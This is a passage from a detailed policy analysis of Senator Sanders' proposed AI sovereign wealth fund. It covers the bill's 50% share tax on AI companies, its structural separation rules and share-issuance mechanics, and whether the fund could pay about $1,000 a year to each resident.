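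*An End to AI Competition?*, from the center-right American Action Forum, objects that the tax would probably reach beyond the industry's leading firms. It would, partly because half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic, each company valued at close to $1 trillion, would give the Fund only about $1 trillion of Sanders' $7 trillion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that the best-resourced developers together probably used under half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A tax on model developers alone would miss the chipmakers and cloud companies that collect much of the money.

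### The five conditions of separation

Many of those companies also have businesses outside AI. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and each has a large business that is older than its AI work. According to Roll Call, the required split is meant to limit the tax to the AI part.

The bill calls the split structural separation. A covered company could not:

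1. conduct any business other than AI;
2. own shares in, lend to or otherwise finance any other kind of business;
3. have an owner that is an entity engaged in any other business;
4. share an officer or director with any entity that is not a covered company;
5. take part in a joint venture with an entity that is not a covered company.

The bill's requirements go well beyond moving AI work into a subsidiary. Alphabet could not keep Google's AI business as a wholly owned company, because Alphabet would still sell advertising. It would have to give up its shares in the AI business, most likely through a spin-off, in which a parent company distributes shares of a new company to its own shareholders.

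Nvidia would face a smaller version of the problem. It sold about $11 billion of graphics chips for video games in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and would have to part with that business even though its gaming and AI chips share much of their design. If the tax applied to TSMC, the company would face a similar problem, because it makes phone chips and AI chips in the same factories.

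Read literally, the lending ban has odd results. A company that gives a bank 30 days to pay a bill has extended credit to the bank. So has a company that keeps cash in a bank account, since a deposit is legally a loan to the bank.

The ban on shared directors would limit who could serve on AI companies' boards. The term "entity" normally includes universities, hospitals and charities, so a professor or a hospital trustee could not join OpenAI's board without giving up the other post. Musk could not run both SpaceX's rocket business and the AI business that it acquired with xAI. The bill does not stop one person from serving two covered companies, but the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, generally forbids that when the two compete.

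### Splitting Alphabet and Microsoft

Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) asked how a large, integrated technology company could tell its AI business from the rest, and compared this to separating online from offline business in 1998. The answer would matter a great deal for Alphabet, which took in more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. Its Gemini models write answers at the top of Google's search results and draft messages in Gmail. The same engineers often work on the models and on the products, and the same data centers serve both.

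If the new AI company got only the Gemini models, the researchers and the business of selling access to them to outside customers, the Fund would own half of a company with huge costs and a modest share of Alphabet's revenue. Search would buy its AI from the new company under contract, which the five conditions allow.

The data centers would probably have to become part of the AI business too, though. The bill defines a data center as all the buildings and equipment on a site, so a site cannot be divided between the AI business and the rest of the company. Even ordinary email servers would belong to the AI business if they stood on a qualifying site. Google would then rent the machines that run Search, Gmail and YouTube from a company half owned by the government.

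Google Search is arguably an AI business too, since it answers questions with Gemini and the bill counts receipts from any business "engaged in activities related to" AI services. On that reading, Alphabet would have little left to split off, and the Fund would get half of nearly the whole company. Axios read the bill roughly this way when it wrote that the government would get half of everything from Amazon to Nvidia.

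Microsoft's AI business would also be hard to separate from the rest of the company. Microsoft put its AI revenue at $13 billion a year in January 2025, already 65 times the threshold, but it sells much of its AI as a feature of other products. Copilot, its AI assistant, comes inside Word and Excel, and customers often pay one price for the bundle, so someone would have to decide how much of that price was for the AI. Azure, its cloud service, rents computers to customers who train models and to customers who store payroll records, sometimes at the same site.

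Meta may be the strangest case because it trains large models but has used them mainly in free apps that earn money from advertising. Its AI revenue looks small beside its AI spending if only direct sales are counted, but almost the whole company is an AI business if the count includes advertising that the models help to sell.

The companies would draw the first version of these lines, and they would have a strong incentive to put as little as possible on the AI side. The bill has no rules for dividing patents, staff, debts or data, or for setting the prices that the two resulting businesses would charge each other. If Google's remaining business paid the separated AI business very little for its services, most of the profit would stay out of the Fund's reach. The Treasury could use its general power to write regulations for the tax to try to prevent the worst of this, but tax authorities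 have fought multinationals over internal prices for decades with mixed success.

### Who could still own an AI company

The third condition, which restricts ownership, is the least detailed and would have the widest consequences. Because it sets no minimum stake, its wording would bar a company with any other business from owning even one share in a covered company.

Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI in the October 2025 restructuring and valued the stake at $135 billion. Later investment rounds have diluted it. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by late 2024, and Google owned 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court filings that The New York Times obtained. None of the three could keep its stake directly, because all have other businesses.

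They might not have to sell. Each could transfer its stake to its own separated AI company, which would seem to be an eligible owner because it would do only AI. The Fund would then own part of OpenAI both directly and through the separated company. Microsoft, for example, owns 27% of OpenAI. The tax on OpenAI would cut that stake to 13.5% and give the Fund 50%. The Fund would also own half of Microsoft's separated AI company, and through it another 6.75% of OpenAI, for a total economic interest of nearly 57%.

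Investment funds have no such option. An index fund that holds Nvidia also holds banks and soft-drink makers, and its own business is investing, not AI. Vanguard's and BlackRock's funds together own roughly 15% of Nvidia, largely on behalf of people saving for retirement. Pension funds, university endowments and venture capital firms would be in the same position. If the condition means what it appears to mean, all of them would have to sell their stakes.

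A wealthy individual would not have to sell, because a person is not normally an "entity" in legal drafting. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could keep the shares he holds in his own name, while a teachers' pension fund would have to sell its shares. That is nearly the opposite of what Sanders wants. Taken literally, the condition would also forbid the Fund itself, because the Treasury is an entity that does other things.

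A court probably wouldn't accept that last result, and the drafters were presumably thinking of parent companies. They could make that clear by replacing "held by" with "controlled by". But the usual test of control is owning more than half of the shares, and under it Microsoft, Amazon and Google could all keep their stakes. A limit of 10% would force those three to cut large holdings while leaving most index funds alone. The bill doesn't set a number, which leaves open who may own a large part of the AI industry.

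### Ninety days

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, would have to make every existing covered company finish its separation within 90 days of enactment. A newly established company would have 90 days from when it met the definition of a covered company. The bill does not explicitly address a company that already exists at enactment but crosses the $200 million threshold years later. According to the U.S. Senate summary, that company would also have 90 days.

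Past break-ups took much longer:

- **Standard Oil:** A trial court gave the company 30 days to dissolve. The Supreme Court thought that too short in 1911 and allowed at least six months.
- **Banks:** In 1933 Congress gave them a year to separate ordinary banking from dealing in securities.
- **AT&T:** The telephone company agreed in January 1982 to give up its local networks, and did so on 1 January 1984.
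- **eBay and PayPal:** A split that eBay's own board had chosen took more than nine months, from September 2014 to July 2015.
- **General Electric:** It announced its division into three companies in November 2021 and completed it in April 2024.

Standard Oil's breakup came closest to Sanders' timetable, but the company was the least like Alphabet. It was a holding company whose subsidiaries already had their own managers and accounts, so the breakup mainly meant distributing their shares. AT&T's breakup is a better guide because its staff and equipment served both sides of the future split, and it took almost two years. A newly listed company must also normally publish audited accounts for several past years, and nobody has kept separate accounts for "Google's AI business" as this bill defines it.

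A short deadline gives companies less time to move patents and employees to the side that the government will not own. But a freeze on transfers, which the bill lacks, would address this problem better than a deadline that no large company could meet. Congress could also let the FTC grant extensions. As written, the separation section does not include extensions, a procedure for approving a plan or a penalty for missing the deadline.

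The tax falls due when the separation is complete or after 90 days, whichever comes first. But it applies only to "the separated entity", which would not exist if Alphabet missed the deadline. The Treasury could then claim half of the whole company, including the search engine, arguing that Alphabet must not gain by being late. Alphabet's lawyers would answer that no tax is due because the entity it applies to doesn't exist. Companies would rush to split on almost any terms if the Treasury's reading won, whereas missing the deadline would cost them less than meeting it if Alphabet's did.

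## How a tax paid in new shares would work

The idea of collecting a corporate tax in new shares is older than the AI boom, and its best-known early advocate did not want the government to have voting rights.

### From Baker's plan to Sanders' bill

Dean Baker, an economist at the left-leaning Center for Economic and Policy Research, proposed in the Los Angeles Times (2017) that corporations give the government non-voting shares, perhaps 25% of their stock, instead of paying corporate income tax. He noted that companies were paying about 23% of their profits in tax when the official rate was 35%, and he blamed loopholes.

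The government would then get the same payments per share as other shareholders. In a blog post on the plan, Baker explains that a company paying its shareholders $2 a share would pay the government $2 a share too. A company that bought back a tenth of its stock would buy back a tenth of the government's stock at the same price. Managers could underpay the government only by underpaying their other shareholders. Baker would also accept a voluntary version, because any company that refused would reveal that it expected to pay less than the official rate, so tax auditors could focus on it.

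*Sharing the Algorithm*, the 2025 article behind Sanders' bill, also proposed a tax paid in shares, but for a different purpose. Bearer-Friend and Polcz wanted the public to have a say in AI companies, so they favored voting shares. They wanted companies to pay the tax in addition to the corporate income tax. They named no rate, but they ruled out a controlling stake. They also insisted that the tax be charged only once, because even a low annual rate would eventually give the government control. At 10% a year, the original owners would own 48% after seven years.

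The article left the type of share open. A company might issue more of each class it already had, or move its AI into a new entity and hand over a stake in it. Congress could also create a special security and choose its votes, board seats and profit rights. Sanders combined the first two approaches by requiring shares of every existing class, but only in the separated AI business. He also set the rate at 50% and extended the tax to later share issues, neither of which the professors had proposed.

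Baker opposes the fund in *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders’s AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. He objects to giving President Trump more power over private business, and predicts that the fund would send still more money to Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. He would rather the government take non-voting shares from companies in every industry. Common Dreams reported his criticism before Sanders had released the bill's text, which may explain his prediction about money. Under the bill, the government would pay nothing for its shares and could not use the fund to rescue a failing AI company. His worry about presidential power applies to the final text as much as to the earlier outline.

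### Doubling the number of shares

Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each, or $200 million in total. To give the Fund half, the company has to issue 100 million new shares, as American Action Forum explains with a similar example. Issuing 50 million would give the Fund only a third. The old owners still have their 100 million shares, but these are now half of 200 million. No cash has come in or gone out, so the company is still worth about $200 million, unless having the government as an owner changes how investors value it. Each share is now worth about $1, and the old owners' holding has fallen from $200 million to about $100 million.

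The company would have to issue the Fund as many new shares of each class as already existed. If it had 80 million ordinary shares with one vote each and 20 million founders' shares with ten votes each, it would issue another 80 million ordinary shares and 20 million founders' shares. If it could issue 100 million ordinary shares instead, the Fund would own half of the company but have only 26% of the votes. A partnership would hand over half of its partners' rights to its capital and profits.

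Matching by class would also weaken investors' protection if a company fails. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which often entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything. If they invested $50 million on those terms and the company later sold for $50 million, they would normally recover all of it. Under the tax, the Fund would hold an equal number of preferred shares with the same claim, so the investors and the Fund would each get $25 million.

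A company's charter limits how many shares it may issue, and raising the limit normally takes a vote of the directors and the shareholders. The U.S. Senate text overrides both the limit and the need for approval, so owners could not block the tax by voting against it. The Fund would pay nothing for its shares, which could trigger provisions in many start-ups' charters that give early investors extra shares if the company later issues stock for less than they paid. The bill doesn't clearly cancel these provisions. If they applied, the investors would recover part of their loss at the expense of founders and staff.

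Companies might also try to pay out their cash before the tax fell due. If a company with 100 million shares bought back 40 million, the Fund would get half of a company with less cash. To discourage this, the bill counts shares as if the buybacks had not happened, so the company would still owe 100 million new ones. But the Fund would then own 100 million of 160 million shares, or 62.5%, while the same section of the bill sets its stake at 50%. The Treasury would have to reconcile the two rules. It would also have to decide how far back to count buybacks, since the bill gives no starting date and some technology companies have bought back stock for decades. A large dividend would drain cash as a buyback does, but the bill has no rule against that.

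### The tax on later share issues

The tax is not really "one-time", because a covered company would owe the Fund one more share for every share it later issued to anyone else. If it sold 100 new shares, it would owe the Fund another 100, giving the Fund half of the 200 newly issued shares. Axios described this as giving up half of the additional equity, which could suggest that the company would owe only 50.

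Suppose that the company in the example raises $20 million from a new investor after it has paid the tax:

| | Before the tax | After the tax | After raising $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier private owners | 100 million shares, $200 million | 100 million shares, $100 million | 100 million shares, $90 million |
| New investor | None | None | 22.2 million shares, $20 million |
| The Fund | None | 100 million shares, $100 million | 122.2 million shares, $110 million |
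| Price per share | $2.00 | $1.00 | $0.90 |
| Whole company | $200 million | $200 million | $220 million |

The investor will pay $20 million only for shares worth $20 million. After the investment, the company is worth $220 million. The Fund's half is worth $110 million and the investor's shares are worth $20 million, which leaves $90 million for the earlier private owners' 100 million shares, or $0.90 each. At that price, the company has to sell about 22.2 million shares to raise $20 million, and it gives the Fund the same number.

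Each dollar raised therefore moves 50 cents from the earlier private owners to the Fund. Those owners would break even only if the company turned the $20 million into something worth $40 million. If the company instead borrowed the money or used past profits, they would break even once the project was worth what it cost. This would give companies a reason to borrow, even when selling shares would be safer.

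Sanders needs a rule like this because AI companies so often raise money by selling new shares. If the tax really were a single payment, the Fund's stake in the example would fall to about 45% after one sale and further with each new one. A company could even issue cheap shares to friendly investors to dilute the Fund's stake.

The tax would also apply to stock given to employees. If a company promised an engineer 1,000 shares before the bill passed and delivered them after the tax began, it would owe the Fund 1,000 shares as well. This would make stock an expensive way to pay people. The Fund, as half owner, would bear half the cost of $1 million in cash pay, but the matching shares would protect it from the cost of $1 million in stock pay, leaving the other private owners to bear all of it. This would affect start-ups with little cash the most. A company could avoid the tax by paying cash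 bonuses tied to its share price, since the tax applies only when it delivers shares.

American Action Forum says the government's stake would be permanently fixed at 50%, but buybacks could push it higher. Many large technology companies buy back shares to offset those they give employees. If the company in the example bought 10 million shares from private owners and then gave 10 million to employees, it would owe the Fund another 10 million, and the Fund's stake would rise to 52.4%. Baker's plan avoids this by requiring the company to buy back the government's shares in the same proportion. Sanders' bill has no such requirement, although the Commission might agree to sell.

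### Penalties and reports

The main penalty for paying too little is a higher rate, 60% instead of 50%. A company with 100 million existing shares would have to issue 150 million new ones, which would be 60% of the new total of 250 million. Its private owners would keep the other 40%.

The wording doesn't quite produce that result, because it adds to the tax the difference between the 60% amount and whatever the company has already paid. If the company had issued 80 million of the 100 million shares it owed, the difference would be 70 million, for a total of 170 million shares, or 63% of the company. If it had filed a return but issued nothing, it would owe 250 million, or 71%. The drafters presumably meant to subtract the tax owed from the 60% amount, rather than the tax paid, which would give a total of 150 million in both cases.

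The penalty also isn't reduced for small mistakes, so a company that was one share short would owe about 50 million more. Under the tax code, accuracy penalties don't apply when a taxpayer had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, which would probably protect most companies that made an honest error.

A company that filed no return would owe a flat $1 million on top of the tax. Leddy describes this as the penalty for failing to remit the tax, but the bill applies it to failing to file. It would replace the usual late-filing charge, which can reach 25% of the unpaid tax, so it would be very light for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Existing law also generally limits accuracy penalties to taxpayers who have filed a return, so a company that filed nothing might avoid the 60% rule. It would still owe the tax, and its executives could be prosecuted, because willfully failing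 to file is a crime.

If a company refused to issue the shares, the Treasury would probably need a court order forcing it to do so. The Treasury normally collects unpaid taxes by seizing property, but it can't seize shares that don't exist yet.

Under the bill, the Internal Revenue Service would find companies that owe the tax through reports from their customers, an idea from Bearer-Friend and Polcz's *Sharing the Algorithm*. A business that spent more than a set amount on AI products in a year, about $32 million at the 2026 level, would have to report each seller's name and address and the amount it spent. The paper cites evidence that people comply better with taxes when someone else reports the transaction. But the reports would miss companies that sell mainly to the public. A chatbot company with a million subscribers paying $20 a month would take in $240 million a year, enough to owe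 the tax, but none of those subscribers would spend enough to have to report it.

### Moving abroad

A company might try to escape the tax by becoming a foreign company. In Pacific Standard's *Should the Government Seize Corporate Stock?*, the French economist Gabriel Zucman warned that Baker's plan would give firms a reason to leave the United States completely. He and Emmanuel Saez later dealt with this problem by keeping the rate low and involving many countries. Their 2022 proposal would have the G20 countries tax the stock of large companies at 0.2% a year and let companies pay in new shares.

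Sanders proposes 50% in one country, so companies would have a far stronger incentive to leave. Under current law, a foreign company that takes over an American one counts as American for tax purposes if the American company's old shareholders end up with at least 80% of the combined business. For AI companies, the bill would lower that threshold to more than 50%. If an American developer merged with a smaller Irish company and the developer's shareholders received 70% of the merged company, it would be foreign under current law but American under the bill.

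A second test covers takeovers by larger foreign companies. Even if the old shareholders received only 30%, the combined company would count as American if its senior managers worked mainly in the United States and at least a quarter of either its staff, its payroll, its assets or its income was there.

The bill makes an exception for a company that does substantial business in its new home country. Under the rules it refers to, at least a quarter of each of the group's staff, pay, assets and income must be there. A developer that moved a quarter of each to Ireland could therefore qualify, even if the rest stayed in California. The tests also don't cover founders who incorporate abroad from the start, or companies that move some of their patents and models but not "substantially all" of their property. And because the new rules would take effect 90 days after enactment, a company that completed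 its move before then could argue that they don't apply to it.

### Compared with a cash tax on profits

A tax on profits depends on how a company measures profit, and much tax planning aims to make profit look small. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite Tesla, which paid almost no federal income tax on more than $11 billion of income over three years. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group, explains that a company can generally deduct the cost of a $500,000 machine at once but can deduct $500,000 in wages only as it pays them. A developer that buys billions of dollars' worth of chips could wipe out its taxable profit this way. The equity tax would not depend on profit, and the Treasury could claim half of a company's shares without knowing what the company was worth.

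The equity tax would also reach gains that the income tax misses. ITEP points out that shareholders owe nothing on a rising share price until they sell, so a founder can become a billionaire on paper without owing income tax. The equity tax would take half of that wealth whether or not the founder sold.

Baker's argument that companies can't cheat the government without cheating their own shareholders works less well for Sanders' bill. After a split, Alphabet's shareholders would at first also own half of its former AI business. If the AI company undercharged Alphabet by $1, they would lose 50 cents through the AI company and gain $1 through Alphabet. Bearer-Friend and Polcz warned of similar manipulation if companies put their AI into a separate entity. A developer could also raise money by selling a percentage of its future revenue instead of shares, or operate as a nonprofit, which has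 no shares to give.

The bill may reduce covered companies' income tax. Businesses can normally deduct excise taxes from their profits. Congress expressly ruled out that deduction for its 2022 excise tax on share buybacks, but Sanders' bill has no such clause. Anthropic could try to deduct the value of the shares it handed over, more than $480 billion at its June valuation, and avoid income tax for years. The Treasury would certainly contest the deduction, but adding one sentence to the bill would prevent the dispute.

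The first payment would fall on whoever owned the shares at the time. Shareholders could not easily pass it on to customers or workers, because the company's costs would not have changed. By contrast, economists generally think workers bear part of a tax on profits, and the Congressional Budget Office has assigned them about a quarter of it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz stress that shareholders are the most able to pay. Axios asks whether diluting retirement accounts and public pension funds would take money from the same average Americans the bill is meant to help. It would take some, but the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of household-held stock, so they would bear most of the domestic burden.

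Private owners would still pay the existing taxes. Of $100 in profit, corporate taxes take about $25, and half of the remaining $75 would belong to the Fund. After a 23.8% tax on their $37.50, private owners would keep about $29, compared with $57 today, losing half of their return. The Committee to Unleash Prosperity (2026), a free-market advocacy group, concluded that not much would be left for investors. It reached that conclusion by adding up a corporate tax of about 25%, a shareholder tax of nearly 25% and Sanders' 50%, although each applies only to what remains after the one before.

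The two taxes differ most in years when a company loses money, because it then owes no income tax and can use the loss to reduce its tax on later profits. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite an estimate that OpenAI would lose about $5 billion in 2024. The equity tax would still give the Fund its full stake in such a company immediately.

The Fund would then share the company's risks. If the $200 million company fell to $80 million, the Fund's half would fall from $100 million to $40 million. *Asset Returns, Portfolio Choice, and Proportional Wealth Taxation* (2026) shows that when a tax takes a fraction of an investor's holding, the state shares in both gains and losses. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders claimed that if AI companies lost value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government." This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares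 and, like other shareholders, would not normally owe the company's debts.

In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, considers this less of a departure than it seems. Following Baker, he describes the income tax as a kind of partnership in which the government takes 21% of the profits and bears part of the losses through later deductions. He sees more of a problem when companies are profitable. A profitable company owes income tax in cash, but AI companies seldom pay dividends, so the government might have to sell shares to get any money from its stake. Each sale would shrink that stake. If the government collected new shares every year instead, it could eventually leave the private owners with almost nothing.

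## Where the $1,000 payments would come from

Sanders wants the Fund to support a public payment of about $1,000 a year to everyone in America. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, and about 342 million people live in the United States, so each would get $1,023. The Center Square, a news service, calculated about $1,045, which implies a population of 335 million, roughly the number in 2023.

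The payment would drop below $1,000 if the Fund were worth less than $6.84 trillion, which leaves little room for error because Sanders' estimate is "nearly $7 trillion" (Associated Press, 2026). A headline in Reason changed the figure to $1,000 a month. That would cost about $4.1 trillion a year and, at a 5% payout, require an $82 trillion fund, more than the value of all companies listed in the United States at the end of 2025.

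### The $7 trillion estimate

The companies would have to be worth $14 trillion for the Fund's half to be worth $7 trillion. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders based the estimate on "current valuations", but neither its press release nor the U.S. Senate summary of the bill lists the companies or explains the method. Gizmodo reported that the estimate came from the valuations of the country's top AI labs. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI and Anthropic were worth only about $1 trillion each.

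Nvidia makes a much bigger difference. Fortune called it a "nearly $5 trillion company" on 1 July. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were together worth about $11.5 trillion at the end of 2025. With those rough values, the size of the Fund depends on who is in it:

| Companies counted | Total value | Fund's half | 5% per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $150 |
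| The same, plus Nvidia | $7 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $510 |
| The same, plus all of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $18.5 trillion | $9.25 trillion | $1,350 |
| Sanders' estimate | $14 trillion | $7 trillion | $1,020 |

Sanders' office could have reached $14 trillion by counting Nvidia, the two labs and about 60% of the other four companies' value, or by counting some large companies whole and leaving others out. The $7 trillion figure is plausible in either case. It could be too low if the Treasury read the bill as broadly as Axios did. But if the big companies put most of their value on the non-AI side of the required split, the Fund might start at little more than half of Sanders' figure.

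The estimate also assumes that the tax would not lower the companies' valuations. Investors value companies on expected profits, which could fall if the Fund's directors put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit. The bill's ownership rule might also force index funds and pension funds to sell at the same time. If investors marked the companies down by 20%, the Fund would start at $5.6 trillion and the payment at about $820. A markdown is likely but not certain. Lenders long treated the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as unusually safe because they expected the government to back them, and some investors might view a company half owned by the Treasury the same way.

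### What Congress would still have to decide

The U.S. Senate text says the shares are "hereby transferred" to the Fund, with no further vote. Money for the public is only "authorized to be appropriated", so Congress would have to pass another law before anyone received a check. The drafters could have made the payments automatic, like Social Security benefits, and the bill's summary suggests that they did by stating that the Fund "will distribute 5 percent" of its value. R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, an attack on the bill from a free-market think tank, went further and described payments of "at least $1,000" to every citizen, though the bill's text contains no minimum.

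The bill limits each year's payments to 5% of the Fund's average month-end value in the same fiscal year, minus the reasonable costs of running the Fund. A later Congress could change this limit. Costs of $1 billion a year would reduce each person's payment by only about $3. Nobody would know the exact limit until the fiscal year ended on 30 September, so Congress would have to appropriate the money by formula or pay it late.

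Congress would also have to decide who gets paid. The bill provides for payments to "the American people" and for a decent standard of living for everyone "in the United States", which are different groups. Limiting the payments to citizens would exclude more than 20 million residents and raise each payment to nearly $1,100. Paying only adults would raise it to about $1,300, but a couple with two children would get $2,600 instead of about $4,100. The bill also doesn't settle whether the payment would be taxable. If it were, someone in the 22% tax bracket would keep about $800.

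The same money is also supposed to help pay for health care, education, housing and the environment. Every $100 billion Congress spent on those would reduce the yearly payment by about $290, and Congress could spend the whole amount on services and send no checks. At $350 billion, the Fund's payout would equal about 5% of federal spending in fiscal 2025, far too little to guarantee everyone health care and housing as well as a check. Congress could also use the payout to replace money it already spends. If it put $50 billion from the Fund into schools and cut ordinary school funding by $50 billion, the schools would be no better off.

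### Cash from company dividends

An appropriation would not help much if the Fund had no cash. According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI companies were not profitable.

The private owners of the other half would receive the same amount per share as the Fund, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion to give the Fund $350 billion. The companies in the S&P 500 together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024.

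Five of the largest companies with AI businesses paid out far less:

| Company | Fiscal year ending | Profit | Company dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | December 2025 | $132 billion | $10 billion |
| Nvidia | January 2026 | $120 billion | $1 billion |
| Microsoft | June 2025 | $102 billion | $24 billion |
| Amazon | December 2025 | $78 billion | None |
| Meta | December 2025 | $60 billion | $5 billion |
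| Total | | $492 billion | $40 billion |

Half of $40 billion would pay each American about $60 a year. Even that estimate is generous, because the table includes profits from advertising, online shopping and office software, most of which the Fund might not share in. To pay out $700 billion, the five companies would have to increase their profits by more than 40% and give all their profits to shareholders.

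Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft put roughly $420 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025, more than their combined profit of about $370 billion. Accounting rules spread the cost of a data center over the years it is in use, so a company can report a large profit and have little cash left.

OpenAI and Anthropic are even further from paying. Munis described both as unprofitable in June. At a valuation of $1 trillion, OpenAI would have to pay out $50 billion a year for the Fund to receive 5% of the value of its half. That is more than three times its 2025 revenue of about $13 billion, though its sales have grown quickly since. Anthropic would have to pay out about $48 billion at its June valuation. Sanders answered "We will see what happens" when a reporter asked what would happen if such companies kept making no profit.

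The Commission could press for larger company dividends, but half of the votes would normally elect at most about half of a board, and a majority of directors must approve a payout. Avi-Yonah suggests that a golden share, a special share with powers beyond ordinary voting rights, could let the government force a payout. He adds that this would fit poorly with a plan built on ordinary shareholder rights. The payout would also take $700 billion out of companies that would otherwise invest much of it, and $350 billion of that would go to the private owners, including the billionaires Sanders wants to restrain.

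### Selling shares, borrowing and derivatives

Under the bill, no distribution "shall require the sale" of shares. This stops Congress from forcing a sale through a spending law, but it doesn't stop the Commission from choosing to sell. The bill also transfers to the Fund any "income or gain" from the shares, and an owner ordinarily realizes a gain by selling. Axios assumed that the Fund could not sell its shares when it asked how the Fund could ever pay out 5%. A court could still read the clause more strictly, since its heading is "Preservation of Equity Interests".

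On the looser reading, the commissioners would have a good deal of power over the payments. Suppose Congress appropriated $350 billion and the Fund had received $20 billion in dividends. If the Commission refused to sell shares, the Treasury could pay out only the $20 billion, unless Congress provided the rest from another source.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the Fund should sell shares. They argue that it would own enough to sell regularly "without diluting the public fund's influence". Avi-Yonah objects that every sale reduces the government's stake, so "ultimately there may be no revenue left".

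Both claims go too far. If the Fund sold 5% of its remaining shares each year and received no company dividends, its stake would fall from 50% to 47.5% after one year, about 39% after five and 30% after ten. Its income could still rise. If the companies grew by 8% a year, the Fund would be worth about $9 trillion after ten years of sales, and 5% of that would be about $450 billion. The Fund would keep its value as long as its shares grew by a little over 5% a year. But Avi-Yonah is right about control, because the first sale would end the Fund's power to block a majority vote on its own. At 47.5% it would still often win, since many small shareholders never vote, but not against a founder with a large block of high-vote shares.

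With proportional buybacks, as in Baker's plan, the Fund would get cash and keep its 50% stake. Nvidia spent about $40 billion on buybacks in the fiscal year ending January 2026, so an equal split would have given the Fund about $20 billion. But buybacks use company cash just as dividends do, so raising $350 billion for the Fund would again cost the companies $700 billion.

The stock market could probably absorb the sales of listed shares. Spread over a year, $350 billion comes to about $1.4 billion each trading day, and investors often trade more than $20 billion of Nvidia shares in a day. Finding buyers is a bigger problem, because the bill's ownership rule, taken literally, would bar pension funds, index funds and most other institutions from buying the Fund's shares. The remaining buyers would mainly be wealthy individuals and other AI companies, so private ownership would become more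 concentrated.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz also suggest using the shares to support government borrowing. The government could then make the payments without losing any shareholder votes, but the bill gives the Commission no power to borrow, and the Treasury can already borrow without pledging shares. Borrowing $350 billion a year would add about a fifth to the federal deficit, which was about $1.8 trillion in fiscal 2025. At 4% interest, the debt would reach about $4.2 trillion after ten years. The plan would make money if the shares' value grew faster than the interest rate, and taxpayers would owe the difference if it didn't.

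Their last suggestion is derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. For example, the Fund might charge investors a fee for the right to buy some of its Nvidia shares within a year at 20% above today's price. If the price rose by 10%, the investors would not use that right, and the Fund would keep both the shares and the fee. If the price doubled, the Fund would have to hand over the shares at the agreed price or pay the difference in cash. The Fund would earn money in ordinary years but give up much of the gain in the best years, which Sanders is counting on to make the payments grow.

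### If values halve or double

The public payment "will probably go up as AI becomes more prosperous", Sanders said in remarks that Gizmodo reported. He had made the same point in his Times article, which his office reposted as *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. The 5% rule works in both directions:

| Company values | Fund | Limit on yearly spending | Per resident | Total company dividends needed to cover it |
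|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $512 | $350 billion |
| Stay the same | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,023 | $700 billion |
| Double | $14 trillion | $700 billion | $2,047 | $1.4 trillion |

If share prices doubled, the cash problem would get worse unless profits doubled too. Share prices often rise years before profits do, so the Fund's spending limit could grow while its cash income stayed flat.

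If AI made owners rich by replacing workers, the payment would rise just as people needed it, an advantage over a tax on wages, which would bring in less. But $2,047 is about 3% of what a typical full-time worker earns in a year, so it would do little for someone who had lost a job. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), which prefers other ways of reaching Sanders' goals, sees a danger in tying public money to the value of AI companies. If Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the Fund's stake in it would double in value, and the government would have a reason to remove regulations that hindered Nvidia.

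Baker thinks a fall is more likely, because AI is probably in "a massive bubble". He notes that Nvidia's market value peaked at about 20% of US gross domestic product, while Microsoft's stayed below 6% during the late-1990s bubble. The comparison gives his view some support, but Nvidia's profits are also much larger relative to the economy than Microsoft's were. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. A fall of that size would reduce the public payment to about $225.

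Averaging over a single year would soften such a crash only briefly. If the Fund was worth $7 trillion at the end of each of the first six months of a year and $3.5 trillion at the end of each of the last six, Congress could spend up to $262.5 billion, or 7.5% of the Fund's value at year-end. The Fund would pay out the largest share of its value just after prices had collapsed. The next year, the limit would fall to $175 billion. Many university endowments average over three years or more to give their budgets time to adjust.

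### Who would bear the losses

Sanders told the Associated Press that the public would lose nothing "even if there is a bust in the bubble". The public would lose no purchase money, but a 50% fall in value would still cost the Fund $3.5 trillion that it could have used for the public. A family relying on $4,000 a year would lose about half of it.

Avi-Yonah is less worried about losses because the government would not have to sell while prices were low. He cites General Motors as a case in which waiting let the government sell at a gain, but the Treasury recovered only about $39 billion of the $49.5 billion it had put into the company. Waiting would also be harder for this Fund. If it depended on sales to make yearly payments, it would have to sell during a crash or stop paying. Avi-Yonah himself acknowledges that holding shares to avoid losses may leave the government without revenue.

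A crash would also reduce other federal revenue. Federal individual income tax receipts fell from $994 billion in 2001 to $794 billion in 2003, partly because of tax cuts and partly because investors had fewer gains to report. If housing or health programs depended on money from the Fund, Congress would have to cut them, raise taxes or borrow while its other revenue was falling.

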